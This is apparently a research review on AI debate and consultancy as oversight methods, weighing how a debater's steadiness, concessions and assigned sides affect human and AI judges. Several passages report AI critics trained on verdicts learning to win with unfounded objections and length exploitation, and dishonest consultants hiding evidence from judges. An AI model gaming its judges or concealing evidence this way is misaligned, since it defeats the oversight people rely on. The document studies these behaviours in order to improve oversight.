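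The person arguing with the AI can't make these allowances. Someone who sees an AI move toward their view after ten minutes of argument will naturally conclude that their argument was good. But if the AI would have moved for anyone, its movement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the quality of the argument. The same is true of the firmness of a model that never moves. People underestimated how far the model had moved, so they may have been less convinced that their argument was good than they otherwise would have been.

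Jiang and colleagues' result for people is also only weak evidence against the influence of steady AI dissent, because their dissenter, GPT-4o, opposed the user at first, as instructed, but did not hold that position for ten minutes. Experimenters who want to test a steady AI dissenter need to measure the AI's position throughout the conversation as well as the person's.

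## Two AI debaters or one AI adviser before human judges

In Jiang and colleagues' study, the AI drifted toward the person it was supposed to oppose. Experiments on AI debate usually avoid this problem. In an October 2026 experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues told every AI debater and lone adviser that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon" its assigned statement. Judges became more accurate after reading two such debaters, but not after questioning one such adviser. Consistency may have given neither debater an advantage because both held their positions, but there are simpler explanations for the result.

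### When a debater is a minority

With two debaters and one judge, there is no minority, because each answer has one advocate and only the judge votes. Moscovici's confederates contradicted what everyone else in the room could see, so the others had to work out why. Debaters are expected to contradict each other, so the judge doesn't need to look for a reason when they do.

A debater can still be a minority in a looser sense. If the judge already believes the opponent's answer, the debater is outnumbered two to one. It may also be defending a claim that most people reject, or opposing a belief that most of a panel of judges holds. The closest match to Moscovici's groups comes after the debate, when the judges on a panel discuss the case and one of them disagrees with the rest. The judges belong to one group and share a task, and no rule requires the dissenter to keep disagreeing.

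A lone adviser resembles a steady dissenter only when it opposes what the judge already thinks. In consultancy, a coin flip decides which answer the adviser defends, so about half of the advisers support the judge's first answer. The average result for consultancy therefore mixes the effects of dissent and agreement.

### Debate and consultancy with 507 people

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and planets around other stars. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. They then chose between two specific ones. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded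 research into them and gave up. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with the wrong general belief.

Participants then read three rounds of argument from Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 100 words per turn, and answered the specific question again. Each AI had to keep the same answer and argue for it coherently. For example, the debater defending the false statement about American policy had to argue throughout as if no reliable supersonic aircraft existed. This kind of consistency is closer to the patterned answers in Nemeth's 1974 experiment than to the simple repetition in the 1969 experiment.

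| | One adviser (80 people) | Two debaters (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the session | 51.25% | 41.3% |
| Right after the session | 48.75% | 57.6% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.65% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.35% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

Of the 507 participants, who were divided among five conditions, 172 were in the two compared here. The gain after debate was statistically significant (p = .028) and the small loss after consultancy was not, but that does not establish that the two formats differ. A simple comparison of the final scores gives a p-value of about .25. Comparing the changes in score gives about .03, before any correction for the number of tests. The people who read debates also started below chance, which left them more room to improve.

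How often people switched answers is more informative than the averages. Among people who began with the right answer, 44% gave it up after talking to one adviser, compared with 11% after reading a debate. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 41% corrected it after talking to one adviser and 35% after reading a debate. Debate was no better at correcting mistakes, and its only advantage was that fewer people abandoned right answers. People who talked to one adviser were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and they ended up 16 points more confident on average.

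People who held the wrong general belief improved most after debate, from 20% to 44% correct, but they still did worse than chance. Those with the right general belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own.

### What an equally steady opponent changes

If people trust an AI more when it never gives way, a lone adviser that never gives way gains that trust whichever answer it defends. Two debaters that never give way gain it equally, so the judge has to choose between them on some other basis.

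The results fit this idea fairly well. About a third of the people who were wrong changed their minds, while few of those who were right did. If steadiness alone had moved people, two steady debaters would have cancelled each other out and left most people with their first answers. The debates favoured the true side, presumably because of the facts its advocate could bring up.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, and these did behave as if the debaters cancelled out. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. After hearing one adviser, judges with the right belief fell from 92% to 75% correct and judges with the wrong belief rose from 11% to 21%, so both groups seemed to defer to the adviser. After a debate, the first group went from 91% to 93% and the second from 13% to 8%. The opponent protected judges from a lone adviser's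 influence, but those with the wrong belief remained mostly wrong. The judges may have kept their assigned beliefs partly because the researchers had instructed them to take those beliefs into account.

None of this shows that steadiness matters to human judges, because no debater or adviser in the experiment wavered. The results would look the same if people ignored steadiness and judged better because they heard both sides. The two formats also differed in other ways. Every turn had the same word limit, so a debate contained about twice as much argument as a consultancy, an imbalance that Michael and colleagues had avoided. Participants read a finished debate but questioned the adviser themselves, and an adviser that answers someone's own questions may be more persuasive than a transcript. Average pay was about £17 an hour for the debate and £11 for the consultancy.

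Another experiment suggests that an opponent's information matters more than its persistence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second AI could agree or disagree with it. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the second AI improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models. The judges did about equally well when the researchers removed every round after the opening statements, which suggests that a single independent objection supplied nearly all of the benefit.

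In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. This resembles how Moscovici and Personnaz expected people to respond to a majority. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs and used no human judges, so it is unclear how far the result applies to people.

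Experimenters could test whether one debater's steadiness offsets the other's by having one side waver, as in the earlier comparison of a steady and a wavering AI. If human judges reward steadiness, the wavering debater should lose more often with the same arguments, including when it is defending the truth. If it loses no more often, debate's advantage over consultancy must come from something other than this offsetting effect.

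### A related question after the debate

Carro and colleagues also ran something close to a test of indirect change. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. In this group 58.4% answered correctly, nearly the same as the 57.6% among people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

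The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result could be due to guessing. Participants had not answered the new question before the debate, so we don't know how many changed their minds about it. They also probably noticed the link between the two questions, because the debaters had been arguing about the existence of supersonic aircraft throughout. In the studies of human minorities, indirect change was largest where people did not notice the link.

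The experiment had no matching group for consultancy, so it can't show whether judges who resist a lone dissenter move toward its view on a related question. Everyone also answered right after the session, so it can't detect delayed change.

### Panels of judges

Some of the 507 participants discussed the debate with others before giving a final answer. They met online for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, and a coordinator posted neutral prompts. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, although this gain was not significant after correction. After the discussion, accuracy was 62%. About 10% of people changed their answer during the discussion, in roughly equal numbers in each direction. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, so the discussion seems to have made people surer of what they already thought.

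In another condition, one person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. One model therefore opposed the person at the start and the other took the person's side, which resembles Lee and Lee's minority condition on a smaller scale. About 14% of people changed their answer, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which is not a significant difference. Without a condition in which people faced only the opposing AI, it is hard to say whether the supportive AI reduced the dissenting one's influence.

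Voting did better than discussion. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and counted each group's majority answer. These majorities were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence gave 46% and 65%, and both gains were significant.

These voters never met, so the gain can't come from social influence. Much of it is arithmetic. The individual voters improved by 13 points, and taking a majority of three turned this into 19. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

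p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is larger than p whenever p is above one half and smaller whenever it is below. A debate that takes people from slightly worse than chance to slightly better will therefore look more effective in groups than in individuals. The formula assumes that the judges make independent mistakes, and discussion tends to undermine that assumption.

Majority and minority influence is easier to see in the panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave two of them one general belief and the third the opposite one, and let them discuss each debate over three rounds. Judges who held the minority answer after the debate switched 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. This is the kind of conformity that Asch studied. Some of the 8.2% may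 have been following the minority, but some would probably have changed their answer after any further thought.

In panels of three copies of one model, lone judges were not more likely to hold out when they were right. Those with the right general belief gave up correct answers 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong one adopted correct answers 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels, which mixed several companies' models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. There, lone judges gave up correct answers 18.7% of the time and adopted them 25.8% of the time. The reversal was larger and statistically significant in panels of seven. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in diverse seven-judge panels and fell from 51% to 48% in uniform ones.

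Carro and colleagues changed the models and the profiles together, so it is unclear which made the difference. Using different models is the more likely reason, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and their agreement adds little evidence. If a developer wants a panel to protect a judge who has noticed something true, several different models would therefore work better than several copies of one.

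Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%, but Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. Much of the loss could therefore come from minority judges who held their position and, under the unanimity rule, blocked a verdict without persuading anyone.

### Judges with and without prior opinions

Most earlier experiments with human judges tried to keep the judges' own opinions from affecting the results. In 2022, researchers found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about a text they hadn't read. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tried longer debates about science fiction stories and had more success. When humans argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they heard from only one adviser. When GPT-4 argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is no real difference.

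Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie or get it to argue convincingly for the other side, which revealed that its assigned answer was false. Human consultants were better at keeping up the pretence, and deceived judges 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A consultant that defends a false answer consistently can therefore mislead even a judge who isn't impressed by its consistency, because it keeps the evidence hidden.

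Newer models will probably be harder to catch. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI persuaders beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the AIs did not have to defend a known falsehood.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debate helped non-expert human judges reach up to 88% accuracy on reading questions (cited in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Here too, the debaters had a text that the judges could not see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, used AI judges and found much smaller benefits when the debaters had no hidden text.

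Rahman and colleagues recruited judges who did have opinions, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, with access to sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Judges could question the AI in both formats, so questioning can't explain the advantage of debate here, though it might in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

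Unlike most of these studies, this one separates advisers that opposed the judge's first answer from advisers that supported it:

| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser opposed the judge: judge switched | 75% of 83 sessions | 51% of 140 sessions |
| Adviser supported the judge: judge switched | 10% of 135 sessions | 19% of 90 sessions |

The first row is probably the best available estimate of how often people give in to one AI that disagrees with them for several rounds on a factual question. Rahman and colleagues write that such disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges switched in about 60% of these sessions. They were only about one and a half times as likely to switch when the adviser was right as when it was wrong. When the adviser was wrong, half of the judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

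When the adviser was wrong, people with mainstream views gave up a right answer 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. This may be because sceptics are used to hearing confident claims they disagree with. But the sample is small and each person judged several claims, so the gap may be partly chance.

The coin flip also makes dissent look worse than it would be in ordinary use. If a judge is right 63% of the time and the adviser picks a side at random, the adviser will be wrong in 63% of their disagreements. A judge who understood this would treat the adviser's disagreement as mild evidence for their own answer. A real assistant that is usually right gives people a much better reason to listen when it disagrees.

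Experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues both suggest that an opposing debater mainly stops people from being talked out of right answers, rather than helping them correct wrong ones. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard from a single adviser. People who were initially wrong corrected themselves about as often in either format. Those who had been most confident in their wrong answers did so slightly more often with a single adviser (42% compared with 33%), but the difference was not significant. Neither experiment varied whether the AI held firm.

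### Training on verdicts

A simple invented model shows where the harm would appear if judges rewarded steadiness whatever the truth. Suppose the log-odds that debater A beats debater B are

a(q_A − q_B) + b(s_A − s_B),

where q is how well the evidence supports a debater's answer, s is how steady the debater is, and a and b are the weights that the judge gives to each. If b is above zero, a debater gains by becoming steadier. So does its opponent, and when both are as steady as they can be, the second term is zero. The judge's bias then has no effect on who wins.

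Debate verdicts could therefore remain accurate even as training made the debaters unable to concede. The harm would come when a developer used the trained model as an ordinary assistant, so tests confined to debates would not detect it. A user talking to the assistant has no second debater to offset the persistence that training rewarded, and, as in the earlier example with likelihood ratios, the model's refusal to back down would no longer be evidence that it is right.

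Nobody has measured b for human judges. The experiments on human minorities make a positive value plausible, but judges in a debate have an obvious reason to discount steadiness, because both sides are trying to win. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, so clinging to a refuted claim could easily hurt a debater's chances.

A model can also learn not to give way without any such bias in the judge, as happened during debate training in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. One copy of a model, Alice, solved a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticized the solution. Bob's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end, it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a version that the researchers had told to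 attack from the start.

Bob's reward explains the change. Bob received whatever share of the judge's votes Alice did not get, so conceding earned it almost nothing. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct solution with probability ε when Bob disputes it, disputing earns ε on average, which beats conceding whenever ε is above zero. This holds even if firmness does not impress the judge, as long as the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Bob was learning to disagree whether or not it had grounds to. It was not learning to hold a position through repeated exchanges, because it spoke only once per problem in the main experiment.

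Even so, the training worked better with Bob than without it. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained alone on the same judge's verdicts and 77.3% for one trained with the correct answers. After its peak, the model trained alone got worse as it learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions, whereas accuracy under debate held up for much longer. This lends some support to the view that an opponent protects a judge even when the opponent isn't honest. The human experiments are consistent with this, since the harm there came from the lone adviser.

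The protection depended on limiting how much Bob could write. Without a limit, Bob soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so the researchers capped its critiques at 150 words or fewer. They think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they made the judge weaker, Bob relied more on unfounded criticism, and letting Alice reply made the verdicts more accurate. But Alice's reply earned the same reward as its original solution, so Alice could only lose votes by admitting a mistake at that stage.

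A concurrent experiment by Wells and others had a less reassuring result. Kenton and colleagues report that training on mathematics problems improved the proposed solutions, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. They suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and the others to restrict its reasoning artificially. Whatever caused the difference, critics in both experiments learned to raise unwarranted objections. A proposer's answers can therefore improve even when the critic's disagreement is very weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

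Honest persuasion may be harder to train. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded Bob when the judge reached the correct verdict, which they checked against known answers. A separate test showed that Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but Bob was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent. If attacking wins votes more easily than informing does, training on verdicts will tend to produce critics that attack.

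An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), supports debate training in general, but the researchers assigned its debaters fixed answers, so training could not make them less willing to concede. All of these training experiments used AI judges, and Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on sycophancy and persuasion to future work. Developers could test for this effect directly and fairly easily by putting a model alone with a user, before and after debate training, and measuring how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies good evidence. If it does so less often after training, the model has become more stubborn, even if its debates are as accurate as before.

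## Debate rules on choosing and changing a position

The rules of a debate determine who picks each debater's answer and whether the debater may change it. They therefore affect what a judge can learn from a debater that never changes its answer. If the rules assign an answer and forbid changing it, the debater's consistency carries no information about whether the answer is correct, though it may still sway the judge.

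A debater's choice of answer may show the judge what the debater believed before the argument began. Keeping that answer gives the judge more information only if the debater was free to drop it.

| Design | Who picks the answers | Can a debater change its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned debate | The rules | No |
| Open debate | One debater picks, and the other must oppose it | No |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer picks an answer, and the critic agrees or disagrees | No |
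| Disagreement resolution | Both debaters | Yes, in every round |
| Prover-estimator debate | One debater picks, and the other gives probabilities | Not applicable |

### Sincere and role-played dissent

People react differently to a dissenter who was told to dissent than to one who wasn't, even if their arguments are word for word the same. Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

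In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. All the participants favoured compensation below $150,000. Each saw messages, written in advance by the experimenters, in which two of the others agreed. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a much higher sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the view they already held.

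In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether it helps a group to know what the devil's advocate really believes. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with a confederate typing the dissent from a script. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the others either did not know the confederate's own view, knew it was the opposite of the script, or knew it matched the script. Participants proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent but not in any of the devil's advocate conditions.

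The case most relevant to AI debate is the devil's advocate who believed the assigned position. The group knew this, so doubts about sincerity can't explain the result. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't persuade that person. The group could learn nothing from the devil's advocate's persistence, since the role required it whatever the person believed. An AI that picks its own answer and then has to defend it is in the same position. Letting debaters choose their sides may therefore not be enough to make judges treat them as sincere.

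Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar among 201 employees and managers. In groups of three, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop people from looking only for information that supported their preference. The real dissenters may also have argued better, a possibility Nemeth ruled out by using scripts.

These results suggest that telling judges the sides were assigned would give them less reason to trust a debater for being firm, but might also make them think less about whichever side they already reject. That would be a loss, because a side's arguments are no worse for being assigned. The loss may be smaller in a debate than in Nemeth's groups, where a single role-player faced a comfortable majority. How much it would affect accuracy is also unclear, because neither of Nemeth's experiments had a correct answer. Disclosure still seems the better default,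 since without it the debaters' firmness may mislead judges.

### Letting a debater choose its answer

A strong model's choice of answer is often good evidence that the answer is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the 2024 paper that introduced open debate, the debater allowed to choose its answer chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

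However, the judges couldn't use this evidence. The researchers ran ordinary debates with assigned sides, then counted a debater as having chosen its side if it was defending the answer that the model gave when asked directly. The experiment therefore shows how well an opponent exposes a model's own mistakes, but it didn't test how judges respond to knowing that a debater chose its side.

Judges who heard a single adviser were about equally convinced by its wrong and right choices. When an opponent argued back, judges caught the wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was no better than with the single adviser, and it was worse on the hidden-text questions.

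The trade-off may come from forcing the opponent to attack everything. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree when it thought the solution was right. In the three pairs of models where this helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that a critic's objection is more informative when the critic could have agreed. Elasky and colleagues also point out that, in training, rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

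A debater's choice of answer is weaker evidence of its own view if it knows its audience. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, established four models' views on 145 moral and contentious questions by asking each question several times and in different words. They then described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the judge's side over their own. A developer who wants the choice to reflect a debater's own view should therefore have it choose before it learns anything about the judge.

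The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared their arguments directly, it rated the ones against their own views higher in quality, mainly because they were clearer and more relevant. So a judge probably can't tell whether a debater is sincere from how polished its arguments are.

### Disagreement resolution

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let both models change their positions. Their method borrows from human mediation and is meant to narrow a dispute to the premise or step that causes it, called the crux.

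1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and list their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it names the stronger argument, which may be its own, the other model's or neither.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
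4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five rounds.
5. A weaker model gives the verdict, and may overrule an answer that both models share.

Tests of the method used 620 expert-level questions, mostly in science and other academic subjects, on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The two pairs of models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

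| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger model in each pair | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have scored 50% by guessing. Debate did no better, which makes it a weak baseline. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points under the weakest judge tested, but lost by about 3 points under stronger judges. Judges who can follow an argument seem to do better when they hear both sides.

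The last row of the table is also a problem for the method, since anyone who knew which model was stronger could have skipped the discussion. But Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on questions selected so that each model started out right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and debate about 42%. So on average the discussions moved models toward the truth. They failed on the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where discussions between GPT-4o and Claude led to the right answer only about 35% of the time.

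When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the two models ended in agreement in 607 of 619 discussions, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of those. Accuracy therefore depended on which model gave way, and the discussions barely tested the idea that a weak judge could settle a dispute by checking one small remaining point.

Because the models were free to give way, keeping an answer could have been a sign that it was right. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept and abandoned right and wrong answers, which is enough for a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio:

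| Model | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 51% | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 41% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 73% | 52% | 1.4 |

These figures pool all the rounds, so a long dispute counts several times. Even so, they suggest that letting the models concede added little information about which answer was right. An observer who gave Kimi's answer a 50% chance of being right should have raised that to only 58% after seeing Kimi keep it for a round. GPT-4o abandoned its answer about 86% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so keeping an answer was no evidence that the answer was right.

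The models' stated confidence was not much more useful. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" as a 75% probability and scored each rating by its squared distance from the outcome. A model that always said "high" would score about 0.06 when it ended on the right answer and 0.56 when it ended on the wrong one. The models scored 0.07 to 0.14 when right and 0.41 to 0.55 when wrong, so they must usually have reported high confidence either way. Jiang and colleagues attribute the method's successes partly to better calibration in those cases, but habitual overconfidence would produce much the same scores.

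More than a third of the discussions ended in an "agreement trap", in which one model starts with the right answer but gives it up, and both settle on a wrong one. Telling the models to resist agreement, or to seek it, barely helped. On one set of 126 questions, these instructions changed the number of correct verdicts by no more than one.

### Prover-estimator debate

Sometimes a debater has good reason to think an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but finding a factor may be far harder, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge. If the rules require Bob to pick one, it will probably pick a range with no factor and lose. Bob will look merely stubborn to the judge, because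 it keeps insisting on an error it can't point to.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in earlier debate experiments without anyone planning it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with it by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
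2. Alice breaks its claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to those.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down in turn.
4. When the claims are small enough, a human judges one of them directly.

In each round before the last, Alice's reward is

w × s × (m − p).

Here p is the probability Bob gave the claim earlier. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from Bob's new probabilities, and m is 1 if the claim follows from those answers and 0 if it doesn't. Alice predicts whether p is too low (s = +1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0). The weight w grows each round. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces m. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so Bob needs to give probabilities that are consistent with each other and with the human's final judgment.

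Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can still express a justified doubt by saying that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but gives Alice's whole argument no chance. Whichever subclaim Alice pursues is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1 and Alice earns little.

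But Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to do well only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some reasonably small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for that majority to disappear, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps and needs all of them, ρ is 10, because doubt about any step casts doubt on the conclusion.

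Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins on average against any estimator if its argument is stable and made of parts it can answer. They also prove that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward without vastly more computing power, even if the argument is unstable. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability. In the revised guarantee, the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so each additional subclaim per level multiplies the bound by about eight.

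This design gives the judge little chance to be swayed by a debater's steadiness. The human rules on one small claim at the end, and Bob's success depends on whether its numbers were right, not on whether it kept to its position. But these proofs are about idealized debaters and assume that the human judges the small claim correctly.

### The case for concession and the case for fixed sides

The main argument for letting debaters concede is that it could make their steadiness evidence that they're right, because a debater that drops positions it can't defend is more likely to be right about the ones it keeps. Judges might also take the dissent more seriously, as Nemeth's participants did when the dissenter was sincere. And a model that practises conceding in debates may be less stubborn when later used as an ordinary assistant.

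Allowing debaters to concede isn't enough to achieve this, because the rewards also have to favour conceding. Kenton and colleagues warn that without constraints on the players, debate training risks producing critics that win by exploiting the judge, and such a critic would gain little by conceding. Suppose conceding earns a fixed reward c, while holding out earns 1 with probability v, the chance of convincing the judge. A debater trained to maximize its reward will concede when v is less than c. It will therefore give up the positions it is likely to lose, and these will be the wrong ones only if the judge is good at spotting errors. With judges as weak as those in Jiang and colleagues' debates, v would be near one half whether the position was right or wrong. Developers could get around this by basing some of the reward on questions with known answers, but they need debate for questions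 whose answers they don't know.

Fixed sides guarantee that the judge hears a case against each answer. This matters most when the debaters are copies of one model, as they were in Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiment. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a coherent line of argument, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward the same position and express it in different words. Two copies will often share a mistake from the start, and if they are free to agree, neither will argue for the right answer. Jiang and colleagues' results can't show how often this happens, because the study excluded every question on which both models began with the same wrong answer.

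A concession may also persuade a human judge more than it should. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, people's acceptance of advice rose sharply when the doubting AI gave in. A judge who sees one expert persuade another has a similar reason to stop checking, but stopping would have been a mistake in more than a third of Jiang and colleagues' discussions.

Keeping debaters on fixed sides seems safer for human judges, who became more accurate after reading standard debates. Letting debaters concede seems more useful when judges are too weak to follow the arguments, provided the debaters are different models and usually know the answer. No one seems to have tested disagreement resolution with human judges, so this assessment could change.

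A debate could also combine the two approaches. Each model would first record its own answer privately. The models would then argue assigned sides for one round, so that the judge hears both cases. Afterwards, each model would say which answer it now accepts and which argument was decisive. The judge would see all of this, including the recorded answers. One round may be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds added almost nothing. This is only a proposal, and it would still need a reward that doesn't punish honest concessions.

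### Proposed tests

The following tests are also proposals. They would show whether human judges reward steadiness in a debate, and whether disclosure stops them.

To test whether steadiness sways judges while keeping the arguments equal, experimenters would make two versions of each finished debate. The first debater would waver briefly in one version, and the second debater in the other. If judges ignore steadiness, the steadier debater should win half the time across the two versions. About 800 independent verdicts would give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 55%.

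**Judges should be told how the debaters got their answers.** Nemeth's experiments could be adapted to test the effect of this without misleading anyone. Experimenters would take two models that had already given different answers on their own, and assign each model the answer it gave. They could then truthfully tell some judges that the models were assigned their answers and could not change them, tell others that each model gave its answer before the debate, and tell a third group nothing about how the models got their answers. All the judges would list their thoughts before giving a verdict. If Nemeth's results carry over, judges who hear about the assignment will be less impressed by a debater's steadiness, but will also list fewer thoughts in favour of the answer they first rejected.

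**Judges would give a second verdict several days later.** Their immediate answer may not last, as in the persuasion follow-ups. They would give the second verdict without rereading the debate, and learn the correct answer only afterwards. The main result would be whether the steadier debater's advantage had shrunk or grown by then, as in the proposed persuasion evaluation.

The delayed verdict would be especially useful for debates that end in a concession. A judge who accepts the answer both models now share may never have thought through the case for the abandoned one. In Martin and colleagues' experiments, attitudes changed by a majority returned to their starting point once people read an opposing message. Experimenters could show judges the abandoned argument a few days later and check whether more of them change their verdict than judges who read a debate in which both sides held firm.
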